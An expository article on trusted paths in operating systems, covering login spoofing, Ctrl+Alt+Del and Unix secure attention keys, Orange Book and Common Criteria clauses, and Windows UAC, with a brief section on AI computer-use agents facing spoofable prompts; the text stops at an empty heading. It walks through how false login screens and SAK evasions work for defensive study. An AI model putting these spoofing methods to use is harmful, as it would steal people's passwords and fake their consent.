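# Trusted path and secure attention sequences in operating-system design, and their use for AI agents

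## How login spoofing works and what a trusted path must provide

A trusted path is a channel between a person and the operating system that no application can imitate, read or tamper with. An operating system needs one when it asks a person for a password or for approval to change the machine, because every other running program shares the same screen and keyboard. The standard example of an attack that exploits the lack of a trusted path is login spoofing, in which an attacker shows people a false login prompt and collects the passwords they type. Anderson (2020), in *Security Engineering*, traces the attack to the first time-shared computers, when many people used the same terminals in turn.

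### The false login screen

The attacker needs an ordinary account and a terminal that other people use, for instance in a university computer room. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker logs in normally, starts a program and walks away.
2. The program prints what an idle terminal would show: the system's banner and the word "login:".
3. The victim sits down, takes the terminal to be free and types a user name.
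4. The program stops displaying typed characters, as the real login does, prints "password:" and reads the next line.
5. It stores the name and password, or mails them to the attacker, and prints "login incorrect".
6. It exits to the real login prompt. The victim types everything again and gets in.

The University of Wisconsin's lecture notes *Protection and Security* give a complete login-spoofing program in eight lines of pseudocode. The notes explain that the victim suspects nothing because people often mistype a password they can't see, so a failed login followed by a successful one is common. Shooting Shark's program in *Trojan Horses in Unix* (1986), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack, copied the banner, the prompts and even the short delay before a real system rejects a password.

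Login spoofing does not require breaking into the machine. Gattin (2005), in *login is vulnerable to local pishing attacks*, quotes a dispute on this point from a bug report for Debian, a Linux distribution. One participant asked how a user could replace the login program on a system that nobody had compromised. The other answered that the attacker only runs a simple script from a normal account, without administrator rights. Protecting the login program's file against changes is therefore no defence, because the victim is typing into a different program.

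The weakness also doesn't depend on password strength. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, called password login a "one-way" scheme because it authenticates the user to the computer but not the computer to the user. In their version of the attack, the intruder diverts the terminal's line to a second computer. This computer imitates the expected one until it has the password, then ends the connection with an unsurprising error message. They noted that the same attack works when users identify themselves with a magnetic card.

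Cryptography can let a user and a computer authenticate each other. Saltzer and Schroeder described a terminal that encrypts its traffic with a key held only by the user and the genuine computer, so that a false computer produces gibberish. The University of Wisconsin notes describe a related method, challenge-response, in which the computer sends a fresh number *x* and the user's side returns *g*(password, *x*), where *g* is a function that does not reveal the password. A false computer obtains only the answer to its own challenge, which it cannot use elsewhere. Both methods protect one machine from another. But a person cannot compute *g* in their head, so they must give the password to a program or device that can, and they still need a way to tell whether it is genuine.

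### Why a closer look does not help

Users cannot reliably detect a fake login screen by inspecting it more carefully, because Windows lets programmers draw anything on the screen, as Hailperin's textbook *Operating Systems and Middleware* (2007) points out. An application that can set every pixel can display an exact copy of the genuine login screen. Any test that a user applies to the image alone, such as checking the wording or the exact shade of the border, gives the same result for both, so a user who accepts the genuine screen will accept the copy. A secret picture known only to the user and the system would let the user distinguish them, but only if no application can read the screen and the user refuses every prompt that lacks the picture.

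Attackers do not need an exact copy of a password window. In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012) imitated the Windows and Mac OS X password windows using ordinary web-page code and showed the imitations to 504 people who had signed up to review online games. The imitations had visible faults. The user-name field was blank, though genuine windows often fill it in, and the text could be the wrong size. The window could not move outside the browser's page area. In the most effective versions, over 20% of participants typed a password that they later admitted was the real one for their computer.

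According to Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, such an attacker must both give the user a reason to enter the password and imitate the prompt convincingly. They had to supply the reason on their own web page, by telling visitors that a game needed new software. At a login screen the user already has a reason, having sat down to log in. Jerry Leichter, whom Stanley (2018) quotes in *Password entry protocols*, adds that login is one of the few cases where the user takes no explicit step to start the exchange. Because the prompt is already there, the user has no earlier action of their own to compare it with.

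### The parts of a trusted path

In *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency define a trusted path as a mechanism through which a user interacts directly with trusted software. Only the user or the trusted software can activate it, and other software cannot imitate it. They took the definition from the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating computer systems. The current glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives nearly the same definition.

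Loscocco and colleagues argue that without a trusted path, malicious software can pose as the system to the user, or as the user to the system. A trusted path must therefore protect both the system's output to the user and the user's input to the system.

The output half of a trusted path assures the user that what is on display comes from the system. Login spoofing succeeds because this half is missing. A mark of authenticity can supply it only if applications cannot produce the same mark. The Linux Documentation Project's *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* considers having the login program flash a running pattern on the keyboard's Num Lock, Caps Lock and Scroll Lock lights. On the Linux systems of the time, however, ordinary users could change these lights, so a false login could flash the same pattern.

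The input half assures the system that a response comes from the user. Loscocco and colleagues describe a user who unknowingly runs malicious software, which then changes the access settings on that user's files. The operating system receives a valid request from the right account and cannot tell that the user never made it. Even if the prompt is genuine, the system records consent that nobody gave if the program requesting permission can also press "Allow". The input half must also keep responses secret, because a program that records keystrokes can capture a password without altering anything. A NIST security control, reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires that the user's responses be protected against both modification by untrusted applications and disclosure to them.

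The user also needs a way to open the channel. In a mailing-list post, Frantz (2003) complained that Red Hat Linux and Mac OS X asked for the administrator's password during online updates in a dialog that any program could have imitated. The user could only enter the password or refuse. Frantz contrasted this with the IBM 3270 terminal, which had a physical online/offline switch. Flipping it made the VM/370 operating system disconnect whoever was logged on and show the logon screen. A user who flipped the switch before logging on could therefore trust that the logon screen came from VM/370. On Windows, the key combination Ctrl+Alt+Del serves the same purpose.

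A trusted path protects users only if they open it before entering a password. *The .NET Developer's Guide to Windows Security* warns that each additional password prompt trains users to type their password whenever a program requests it. Users with that habit will answer a false prompt without first flipping the switch or pressing the key that opens the trusted path, so the system has no chance to intervene.

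### The software between the person and the system

So far "the system" has meant everything the user must rely on. The technical term is the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system's security rules to hold. A malicious program outside the TCB should be unable to break those rules, but a single fault inside it may be enough to break them. Hailperin points out that an attacker could replace Windows with other software, so that Ctrl+Alt+Del proves nothing, and that the defence is physical security. Anderson describes the equivalent at cash machines, where criminals attach devices that copy the card and film the customer entering the PIN, while the bank's software may still be running correctly.

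The kernel, the central part of the TCB, runs with the processor's full privileges and controls the devices. Applications run in a restricted mode and reach the disk, the network or the keyboard only through the kernel. The operating system can therefore reserve a key combination, because the kernel can act on the keys before any application receives them.

On a graphical desktop, the user must also trust the display server (or compositor, or window server). Each application typically draws the contents of its own windows, and the display server stacks and combines them into the final screen image. It also routes input to the windows. A key press goes from the keyboard to a kernel driver, then to the display server, and then to the window with keyboard focus. The display server sends a mouse click to the topmost window under the pointer. *Murphy's law and computer security* reasonably treats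 a connection to the X server, the traditional display server on Unix, as a connection to the user's keyboard, screen and mouse.

An application normally draws only inside its own windows, but a window may have no border and fill the whole screen, so this limit does not stop a false login screen. To provide a trusted path, the display server would have to reserve some part of the screen, or some moment, for the system alone. The display server itself must also be trustworthy. *Login Spoofing*, a documentation page from the security-focused Linux distribution Kicksecure, warns that malware in control of the graphical system could block a user's attempt to switch to a text console and then simulate the console's login prompt.

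An overlay is a window that one application draws on top of another's. Overlays have many legitimate uses, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues observe that Windows and Mac OS X often place their own password windows over other programs' windows. Users have therefore learned to expect system prompts while using other programs, which made the forged windows plausible. An overlay can also interfere with a genuine prompt. It can hide the description of the request but leave the "Allow" button exposed, or show different text and let clicks pass through to the prompt beneath. Either way, the user agrees to a request they have not read. The output half of the trusted path must therefore apply to what appears on the monitor, not only to what the trusted program draws.

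The corresponding problem on the input side is synthetic input, meaning keystrokes, clicks and touches generated by software rather than a physical device. Operating systems provide functions for creating it because on-screen keyboards, remote-desktop tools and automated software testing depend on it. These events usually follow the same route as hardware events, so the receiving application may not be able to tell them apart. If a "Yes" button accepts every click, the program requesting approval can click it itself. To protect input, a system must either refuse synthetic events at its trusted prompts or keep a record of each event's origin that applications cannot falsify.

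### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. In the simplest form, a controlling program takes a screenshot and sends it to an AI model, together with the user's task and a history of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates or a line of text to type. The controlling program carries out the action as synthetic input and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something else stops it. If a password window appears, the model must judge from the image alone whether the window belongs to the operating system, and any application could have drawn that image. The operating system receives clicks that came from software, and its designers must decide whether such a click may ever count as the user's consent.

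## Stating the requirement: the Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The trusted path became a formal requirement in the 1980s, when the US government began to rate the security of commercial computer systems. It rated them against the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC), commonly known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The criteria first appeared in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a standard that all its branches had to use.

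The criteria sort products into ranked classes, and each class keeps or strengthens the requirements of the one below. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, who helped write the criteria and was chief scientist of the government's computer security centre, recalls a dispute over this form. Anne-Marie Claybrook of the MITRE Corporation proposed a menu from which developers would pick the requirements that suited an application. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, successfully argued that procurement officers needed a short ranked list because they knew how to specify purchases but not how to compare competing technical designs.

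| Class | Name | Main addition | Trusted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | None: the product failed to meet any higher class | None |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Users log in and control access to their own files | None |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | An audit log traces actions to individual users | None |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | The system labels data by sensitivity and enforces access rules based on the labels | None |
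| B2 | Structured Protection | The TCB has a modular structure and a fully defined interface | For login |
| B3 | Security Domains | The TCB is simple enough for thorough analysis and testing | For login and other operations |
| A1 | Verified Design | Developers use formal methods to verify the design | Same as B3 |

### The B2 and B3 clauses compared

At B2 the TCB must support a trusted path "for initial login and authentication". B3 extends this to any occasion that needs "a positive TCB-to-user connection", such as login or a change of "subject security level". A subject is, roughly, a program running on a user's behalf, and its security level determines which classified data it may read and write. A user who is wrong about the current level may type secrets into a file that people without clearance can open. B2 already requires the TCB to report each change of level at once and to display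 the current level on request. But its trusted path clause covers only login, so it does not stop an application from displaying a false level. The B3 clause prevents this because it also covers changes of level.

The two classes also differ on who may open the path. At B2 only the user may. Early systems used the terminal's BREAK key for this because, according to myctrl.tools, it sends a signal rather than characters that a program could fake. At B3 either "a user or the TCB" may open the path. In the National Security Archive's digitised copy of the 1985 standard, the B3 paragraph has "a user of the TCB", which would let only users open the path. But "or" is almost certainly correct, because the A1 paragraph, the appendix and the glossary all allow the TCB to open the path too, and the standard describes A1 as functionally equivalent to B3. Neither wording lets an application open the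 path.

B3 also requires the path to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". The glossary, which Schaefer calls something of an afterthought, defines neither phrase. "Logically isolated" most naturally means that software keeps the path separate, so that no application can read from it or write to it, even though it shares a keyboard and screen with everything else. "Unmistakably distinguishable" concerns what the user can perceive.

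This last requirement makes sense once the system may open the path. At B2, the user's own key press is the evidence that the system has answered, but a prompt the user did not request lacks that evidence. A later NIST control, which myctrl.tools' *Irrefutable Communications Path* reproduces, explicitly links the two by requiring that the user be able to recognise the source unmistakably if the system can open the path. The control suggests showing the prompt in an area of the display other applications cannot access, or marking it with an identifier they cannot forge.

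### Why the lower classes did without it

The requirement directory in the Department of Defense's *Orange Book Appendices* lists no trusted path requirement at C1, C2 or B1. The standard does not explain the omission directly, but its description of C1 suggests one reason. C1 assumes that users cooperate and work with data of the same sensitivity. Its controls are meant to keep them from accidentally reading or destroying each other's files, whereas login spoofing is a deliberate attack by a user.

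The other reason is that products in the lower classes were often existing operating systems with security features added, so their TCB covered much of the system. A trusted path would have connected users to a large body of software that evaluators could test but not analyse thoroughly. B2 is the first class in which developers must identify every element of the TCB and define its user interface completely.

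The drafting process probably contributed too. According to Schaefer, the drafters wanted a vendor with a good C2 product to be able to reach B1 by adding labels, so they kept other new features out of B1. Schaefer admits that this restriction sometimes made the placement of requirements look random.

The omission weakened auditing at C2, which requires a log that ties actions to individuals. If an attacker steals a password with a false login screen, the attacker's actions are logged under the victim's name. B1 contains a small precursor of the trusted path. When an authorised user sets the security level of a single-level device, the user and the TCB must be able to "reliably communicate".

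### How evaluators judged Windows NT

A product had to meet every requirement of a class to earn its rating, but evaluators could also credit it with individual features from higher classes. US evaluators, for example, rated Windows NT C2 overall and credited it with meeting the B-level trusted path requirement. Windows NT fits the B2 wording because its trusted path is used for login and the user opens it. The user presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, a combination that Windows withholds from applications, and the screen that follows asks for the password. B2 does not explicitly require the logon screen to look different from a forgery.

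Schaefer reports that some of the people who wrote the criteria had opposed this kind of credit, objecting that a feature without the supporting assurances would help vendors advertise "a false sense of security". C2 provides much less assurance than B2. At C2, testers check that the security mechanisms work as documented and search for obvious flaws. At B2, a team analyses the design documents, source code and object code, and must find the TCB "relatively resistant to penetration". The credit is good evidence that Windows NT had a mechanism of the right kind, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could not defeat it through a fault elsewhere in the TCB.

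Evaluators also had to settle what the criteria meant. Schaefer recalls that the authors often disagreed about their own terms when evaluators consulted them. The centre came to treat its interpretations as case law, and a single one could take from weeks to years. The phrase "unmistakably distinguishable" poses the same difficulty, because the standard sets no test for it. Its security testing rules cover documents, code and penetration attempts, but do not require trials with ordinary users.

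### The Common Criteria version

The Common Criteria, which succeeded the TCSEC, works much like the menu that Schell had opposed. A protection profile states the security requirements for a type of product, and a security target states them for one particular product. Whoever writes either document chooses requirements from a catalogue and fills in the blanks. The catalogue, Part 2 of the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), uses the term TSF for the security functionality of the product under evaluation, which corresponds roughly to the TCB.

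The requirement for a trusted path is FTP_TRP.1, which has three elements:

1. FTP_TRP.1.1 requires a path between the TSF and its users. The writer specifies local users, remote users or both. The path must be "logically distinct from other communication paths" and provide "assured identification of its end points". It must also protect the data from modification, disclosure or other violations, as the writer specifies.
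2. FTP_TRP.1.2 requires the TSF to let certain parties open the path. The writer chooses from the TSF itself, local users and remote users.
3. FTP_TRP.1.3 requires the TSF to insist on the path for certain services. The writer may select initial user authentication, name other services, or do both.

An annex warns that without a trusted path, passwords can be stolen, which undermines accountability, and false displays can lead users into harmful actions. False displays are not limited to login, which is a reason to name other services in the third element. For example, the annex on session locking says that if a profile includes both locking and a trusted path, locking must be among the services that use the path.

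The requirement for a trusted channel, FTP_ITC.1, follows the same pattern, but the channel connects the TSF to another trusted product instead of a person. Its first element requires a logically distinct channel with identified end points and protected data. The second lets the writer choose which of the two products may open the channel, and the third lists the functions for which the TSF must open it. An example in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) offers a choice of the cryptographic protocols IPsec, SSH, TLS and HTTPS.

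Like challenge-response login, these protocols protect one machine from another. A trusted path to a remote user therefore still depends on the user's computer to show the server's messages accurately and pass on only what the user typed.

### Weaker, or only more general?

The Common Criteria are stricter than the TCSEC in some respects. The TCSEC requires a system to "support" a trusted path for login, and a system might meet that requirement even if it also accepted passwords by another route. FTP_TRP.1.3 rules this out for the services it names. The Common Criteria also explicitly cover both halves of the trusted path, while the TCSEC clauses mention neither modification nor disclosure and rely on the phrase "logically isolated" to cover both.

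FTP_TRP.1 lets the system open the path, as B3 did, but B3 also required the path to be unmistakable. FTP_TRP.1 has no equivalent phrase about what the user must be able to recognise, though an evaluator could read "assured identification" as covering this. A writer may also select the TSF as the only party that can open the path, which leaves users no way to summon the system. B2 would not allow this. FTP_TRP.1 also drops the word "exclusively", so the element lists who may open the path without expressly forbidding anyone else.

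The choices within FTP_TRP.1 can also allow weaker protection than its general description suggests. According to the introduction to the trusted path requirements, untrusted applications can neither modify user responses nor read them, but the first element allows a writer to select only one of these protections. A product that protects local users against both modification and disclosure and lets them open the path at any time could claim FTP_TRP.1, and so could a product that protects remote users only against disclosure and opens the path only when the system chooses.

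FTP_TRP.1 is therefore more general than the TCSEC clauses, and meeting it guarantees less on its own. A strict profile can match or exceed B2, but a buyer has to read the selections to know whether it does. This supports Schaefer's complaint that the Common Criteria produce many slightly different policies that even sophisticated customers will struggle to compare. FTP_TRP.1 also has no dependencies on other requirements, whereas a full B2 rating also required a structured TCB and resistance to penetration.

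### Six questions for any design

The two sets of criteria can be combined into questions that apply equally to a login screen, a permission prompt or a confirmation on a phone:

1. Which operations use the trusted path, and does the system refuse to perform them by any other route?
2. Who can open the path? Can users open it whenever they want, and can an application open it or block it?
3. How does the user know that a prompt comes from the system, and could an application produce the same sign?
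4. How does the system know that a response comes from the user and not from software?
5. While the path is open, can an application read, change or cover anything that passes along it?
6. Which hardware and software must work correctly for the other answers to hold?

A design may protect login well but later prompts in the session poorly, so each type of prompt needs its own assessment. The B2 clause that Windows NT met covers only login and who opens the trusted path. It does not explicitly forbid software from clicking a button on the user's behalf or drawing over part of a prompt.

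## Reserving a key sequence: Ctrl+Alt+Del and the Unix secure attention keys

A secure attention sequence (SAS) is a key or key combination that opens a trusted path and that only the operating system can receive. Unix systems call it a secure attention key (SAK). The best-known example is Ctrl+Alt+Del in Windows NT and its successors. Users don't have to judge whether a login screen is genuine. They press the keys whatever the screen shows, and the system either switches to its own login screen or kills the programs that could be imitating it.

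### One press of Ctrl+Alt+Del

Winlogon is the Windows process that manages logging on and locking. According to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*, it registers Ctrl+Alt+Del during startup, before any other program can, and then creates three desktops. Each desktop is a separate set of windows with its own access permissions. One is for Winlogon's dialogs, one is for the user's applications, and one is for the screen saver. Only one desktop at a time is visible and receives input.

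A press of the keys then has the following effects:

1. The keyboard driver passes the key presses to the Windows code that handles windows and input.
2. This code looks the combination up in a table of hot keys, which are combinations that programs have registered. Nakajima, in *Detecting Hotkey-Based Keyloggers Using an Undocumented Kernel Data Structure*, located the table in Windows 10 by reverse engineering. It is in kernel memory, out of reach of ordinary programs.
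3. The combination matches Winlogon's entry, so Windows sends a hot-key message to a window that Winlogon keeps for this purpose.
4. Winlogon switches to its own desktop. The user's desktop disappears from the monitor and stops receiving input.
5. Winlogon calls up the dialog that suits its current state: a logon prompt if nobody is logged on, an unlock prompt if the session is locked, or a menu of security options if someone is logged on and the session is unlocked.

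At step 2, ordinary programs cannot claim Ctrl+Alt+Del because Winlogon already holds it. They can register other hot keys, and Nakajima describes keyloggers that capture typing by registering every letter and digit. A custom keyboard layout cannot disable Ctrl+Alt+Del either, although many people had asked Microsoft for one that would (Kaplan 2005, *Sorry folks, MSKLC cannot trap CONTROL+ALT+DELETE*). Access permissions add a second barrier at step 4. The user's programs can access the application desktop but not Winlogon's, so they cannot draw over the password dialog or read what the user types there.

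Neither barrier stops software with higher privileges. A CodeProject article shows how to intercept the message at step 3 by injecting code into Winlogon, which requires a powerful debugging privilege. In *Trapping Ctrl-Alt-Del*, driver developers discuss catching the keys even earlier, in a filter attached to the keyboard driver. Software with that much access can already alter the trusted computing base, so a reserved key sequence cannot protect against it.

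Before Windows Vista, a replaceable library called the GINA drew the dialogs in step 5. A component called Logon UI has drawn them since, but Microsoft's *Windows Interactive Logon Architecture* confirms that Winlogon still registers the sequence during startup.

### Why Microsoft chose those keys

On earlier PCs, Ctrl+Alt+Del restarted the machine. In Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005), the Windows engineer Larry Osterman recalls that it was chosen for this reason. Jim Kelly, the security architect for NT, needed a combination that no application could intercept, and Ctrl+Alt+Del was the only one that no existing program used. Reserving another Ctrl+Alt combination, such as Ctrl+Alt+Space, would have broken existing software, and Osterman describes compatibility as "job 1" for Windows.

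A reader's comment below the article points out that Ctrl+Alt+Del is secure because of the way Windows handles the keys. The lack of earlier uses only made the combination convenient. Microsoft could have protected Ctrl+SysRq in the same way, but that would have broken any program that used it.

Osterman also concedes that a user who doesn't know which operating system is running has to restart the computer to be sure it is Windows NT.

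Bill Gates later called the design "a mistake", according to *The day ctrl-alt-delete stopped killing things and started letting them in* (2026). A single dedicated button would have been easier to press and explain. Microsoft's Raymond Chen (2022) notes that machines sold as "Tablet PCs" had a secure attention button on the case.

### Killing the programs on the terminal: Linux and AIX

*Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling* (Morton, 2001) describes the Linux kernel's SAK as a way to kill every program that could be posing as the login prompt. The system then starts a fresh prompt. Linux already used Ctrl+Alt+Del to reboot, and Ctrl+Alt+Backspace had a special meaning for the X server, so Morton suggested Ctrl+Alt+Pause. An administrator has to assign the keys, and only an administrator can change them. Kernels built with the "magic SysRq" emergency commands also offer Alt+SysRq+K,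 although a setting can disable it.

The SAK kills the processes that have the terminal open. On a graphical desktop these include the X server, so every graphical application loses its display. They can also include harmless background services that opened the console at startup and never closed it. Morton gives the mouse service gpm and the task scheduler cron as examples, and warns that one major distribution's startup scripts left all its services vulnerable to being killed this way.

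The kernel's own documentation limits what users should expect. Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Magic System Request Key Hacks* warns that Alt+SysRq+K is "not a true SAK like the one in a c2 compliant system". Morton repeats a similar statement and adds that he does not know the reason for it. The reference to C2 is puzzling, because the Orange Book requires no trusted path until B2. The Linux SAK does have real weaknesses, however, and other kernel and system developers have described two of them:

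- A malicious program can hide its access to the terminal. On Unix, a program uses an open file or terminal through a handle called a file descriptor, which it can send through a local socket. Horn (2017), in a message to kernel developers, quotes a comment in the source code admitting that the SAK misses descriptors in transit. The program sends the descriptor to itself, closes its own copy and collects the one in the socket after the SAK has run. Horn would be surprised if anyone relied on the SAK.
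- A malicious program can come back. Lennart Poettering, a developer of the Linux system manager systemd, points out that a user with access to the console may have other processes that can open it again as soon as the SAK has killed the first ones.

Poettering also considers the method too drastic. If the system's first process is writing a status message to the console when the user presses the keys, the SAK kills that process and crashes the machine.

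AIX, IBM's version of Unix, uses Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+R. This sequence also stops the programs using the terminal. According to IBM's *Using the Secure Attention Key*, a user who presses the keys at a genuine login screen gets a new login screen. If someone is already logged in, AIX instead starts a trusted shell, a command prompt that runs only trusted programs. A user who gets this shell at what looked like a login screen can tell that the screen was false and was drawn by a program in someone's session. IBM tells the user to run the "who" command to find out whose session it is, then log off.

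AIX users get this protection only if an administrator sets it up. The terminal and the user's account must both allow the SAK, and Delinea's *aix.user.attr.tpath* lists "nosak", which disables the key, as the default for accounts. The document recommends this setting for users who transfer binary data that may contain the SAK. Ctrl+X and Ctrl+R are ordinary control characters, so a file sent over a terminal line can contain those two bytes and trigger the SAK by accident. The BREAK signal on older terminals avoided this problem.

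### Switching away instead of killing

Windows hides the user's programs but leaves them running. Systemd version 257 brought a similar design to Linux, using Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc (systemd, 2024). A service called logind watches the keyboard for this combination, whichever session is in the foreground. When the user presses it, logind signals the login manager, the program that draws the graphical login screen. The login manager is then supposed to switch to its own screen. The old session keeps running but loses control of the keyboard, mouse and display.

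This arrangement preserves the user's work and does not depend on finding every process that holds the terminal open. But the user must trust three more components: logind, the message system that carries the signal, and the login manager. If the login manager does not act on the signal, the false screen remains.

Support in login managers arrived separately. In a July 2024 comment on *kscreenlocker crash recovery advice doesn't make sense when there are no VTs* (2023), bluescreenavenger reported that SDDM, often used with the KDE desktop, responded to the signal, while changes to GDM and LightDM awaited review. GNOME's GDM has since added support, according to a Debian change log. systemd's *logind.conf(5)* lists the feature as on by default. Applications can ask logind to let them handle the power and sleep keys, but not the secure attention key.

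Windows users who press Ctrl+Alt+Del out of habit on these Linux desktops do not get a trusted path. SUSE's *Disable reboot when ctrl-alt-del is pressed* explains that GNOME treats the sequence as a logout shortcut, which users can reassign, and that systemd forces a reboot if someone presses it more than seven times in two seconds.

### Tablets, remote sessions and software that raises the sequence

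A tablet may have no keyboard, so Windows accepts hardware buttons instead. According to the same article by Chen, if the device has power and volume-down buttons, Windows displays instructions to press those two together. If the device has a Windows key on the bezel, the instructions are to press that key and the power button. If a keyboard is attached, the instructions also include Ctrl+Alt+Del. Windows relies on the manufacturer's description of the hardware, which can be wrong. One reader's laptop displayed instructions to press a "Windows Security button" that the reader could not find, and Chen guessed that the manufacturer had set the Tablet PC flag by mistake.

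Users who log on to Windows with a smart card do not need to press Ctrl+Alt+Del. Microsoft's *Sending Messages to the GINA* lists card insertion among the attention events that Winlogon reports.

In a remote session, the computer in front of the user acts on Ctrl+Alt+Del before the remote-control program can forward it, so the remote machine needs software that can trigger the sequence for the user. Virtual machines have the same problem. *Add Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc key command for logind's SecureAttentionKey* (n3rdopolis, 2025) added a menu command to the program virt-manager that sends the new Linux combination to a guest system.

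On Windows, programs trigger the sequence by calling SendSAS. According to Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)*, only services (background programs that Windows manages) and programs with the UIAccess flag, which exists for accessibility tools such as on-screen keyboards, can do this. A UIAccess program must be digitally signed and installed in a protected folder, and User Account Control, the Windows system for approving administrative actions, must be on.

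The machine's policy must also permit the call. Administrators can allow services, accessibility programs, both or neither. If they leave the policy unset, only accessibility programs already running on the secure desktop can raise the sequence, according to *Disable or enable software Secure Attention Sequence*. The secure desktop is the protected desktop that Winlogon uses, and Windows can also show consent prompts there.

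RealVNC's *I can't send a Ctrl-Alt-Delete combination to my Windows computer* explains that the company's remote-control server cannot send the sequence under the default policy. One of the server's own settings overrides the policy, because the server runs with administrator privileges. A sufficiently privileged service can therefore change the policy rather than be restrained by it.

A program that uses SendSAS to trigger the sequence makes the genuine system screen appear but gains no access to what the user types there. This limits the danger, but the screen's appearance no longer proves that a person pressed the keys. The Orange Book's B2 class would not have allowed a program to trigger the sequence, and B3's exception for the trusted computing base fits a trusted system service better than an accessibility program from an outside company.

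### Machines that do not require the sequence

The Windows policy "Interactive logon: Do not require CTRL+ALT+DEL" is worded as a negative, so enabling it removes the protection. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* explains that the option exists for people whose physical impairments make it hard to press three keys at once, and warns that using it exposes passwords to false sign-in screens.

Many machines don't require Ctrl+Alt+Del at logon because the requirement is off by default. In the Windows Server 2003 period, Microsoft required the sequence by default on computers joined to an organisation's domain but not on stand-alone workstations. Starting with Windows 8, domain computers no longer required it by default, according to the policy's own description, which CloudInfra's *Enable/Disable CTRL+ALT+DEL Key Logon using Intune* reproduces. Microsoft's page for Windows 10 and 11 contradicts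 this, listing a default for client computers that would require the keys. The policy's description is more likely to be right because it records the change by version, and iTechtics, a Windows help site, also reports that the requirement is off on client PCs and on for servers.

Security checklists still recommend requiring Ctrl+Alt+Del at login, including the Windows 11 checklist in Tenable's *Ensure 'Interactive logon: Do not require CTRL+ALT+DEL' is set to 'Disabled'*. The benefit depends on who uses the machine. In a university computer room, the sequence defeats the classic attack, in which another user leaves a false login screen running. On a personal laptop, malware that can show a false login screen already runs in the owner's account and may be able to steal files or record typing without one. The sequence is still useful there against a full-screen web page that imitates a login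 screen, because the page doesn't have that access.

### A false screen that never asks for the sequence

Even when the system requires the key sequence, an attacker's fake logon screen can skip it and show a password box. A reader raised this objection to Osterman in 2005, writing that most people would type their password into anything that looked like a logon prompt instead of wondering why they had not had to press the keys.

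Windows uses Winlogon's protected desktop to show the notice that tells users to press Ctrl+Alt+Del, as Microsoft's *WlxDisplaySASNotice function (winwlx.h)* specifies, but an application can draw an identical notice on its own desktop. Users therefore cannot rely on the notice and have to press the keys out of habit, whether or not the screen tells them to.

Password prompts that appear after logon make this habit harder to keep. Kaplan refused to type his password into a dialog that Microsoft Outlook displayed to reauthenticate him, because any program could have imitated it. He suggested that Outlook instead tell users to press Ctrl+Alt+Del and enter the password there. GNOME's *Implement Secure Attention Key* proposes a similar rule for Linux, under which every system password prompt would show its password field only after the user pressed a reserved key combination. The person who proposed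 it had accidentally typed their own computer's password into a prompt inside a virtual machine. Under the proposed rule, the reserved keys would have gone to the real desktop, and the virtual machine's prompt would not have responded.

### A false screen that reacts to part of the sequence

A more careful attacker also imitates the notice. The attacker might log on to a shared Windows machine and leave a full-screen program running that displays "Press Ctrl+Alt+Delete to log on". The program cannot intercept the full combination, but it receives Ctrl and Alt as ordinary key presses. It shows a false password box as soon as both are down, and the attacker hopes the victim will believe that all three keys produced it.

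If the victim completes the sequence, the attack unravels:

1. The victim presses Ctrl and Alt, and the false password box appears.
2. The victim presses Delete a fraction of a second later. Windows recognises the full combination and notifies Winlogon.
3. Winlogon switches to its own desktop, so the false box vanishes and can no longer receive typing.
4. Winlogon's state is "logged on, not locked", because the attacker's session is still open. It therefore calls the function described in Microsoft's *WlxLoggedOnSAS function (winwlx.h)*, or its equivalent in later versions, and not the one for a machine where nobody is logged on.
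5. The victim sees a menu with choices such as locking the computer or logging off, where a genuine logon would have shown a password prompt.

The attacker cannot fix the mismatch because the false screen can run only while the attacker is logged on, which is when Winlogon shows the menu. Locking the session would make Winlogon show a password prompt, but it would also replace the false screen with the genuine lock screen. The AIX trusted shell exposes a false login for the same reason.

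The victim still has to understand the menu. Logging off ends the attacker's session and leads to the genuine logon screen, but cancelling returns to the attacker's desktop, where the false password box is still open. A victim who mistakes the menu for a glitch may cancel it and type the password. The attack also succeeds if the box appears once the victim has pressed Ctrl and Alt, and the victim lets go without pressing Del, because Windows never receives the complete sequence.

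## Showing the consent prompt on a separate desktop: Windows User Account Control

A user opens the trusted path by pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del, whereas a program triggers a permission prompt by requesting more privileges. The operating system must then ensure that the answer comes from the user and not from the program. Windows does this through User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista. By default, Vista shows UAC prompts on the secure desktop, the protected desktop that Winlogon also uses for passwords.

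### Why administrators needed a prompt

Windows XP made every account created during setup an administrator account, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*. Any program that such a user started, including a malicious one that arrived by e-mail, could change system settings. Standard users could not change the time zone or install a printer, and many applications ran only for administrators. To get administrator rights for one task, a standard user had to log off, switch accounts or use the "Run as" command. Most people therefore stayed administrators while they browsed the web and read e-mail.

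UAC lets these users remain administrators but withholds their extra rights until they approve a particular task. Windows attaches an access token to every process. The token records the user's groups and privileges, and Windows checks it when the process tries to open a file or change a setting. When an administrator logs on, Vista creates a full token and a filtered token that lacks the administrator privileges. It uses the filtered token to start Explorer, the program that provides the desktop and taskbar, and programs the user launches from Explorer inherit that token. A standard user gets only a standard token.

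### From the request to the click on Yes

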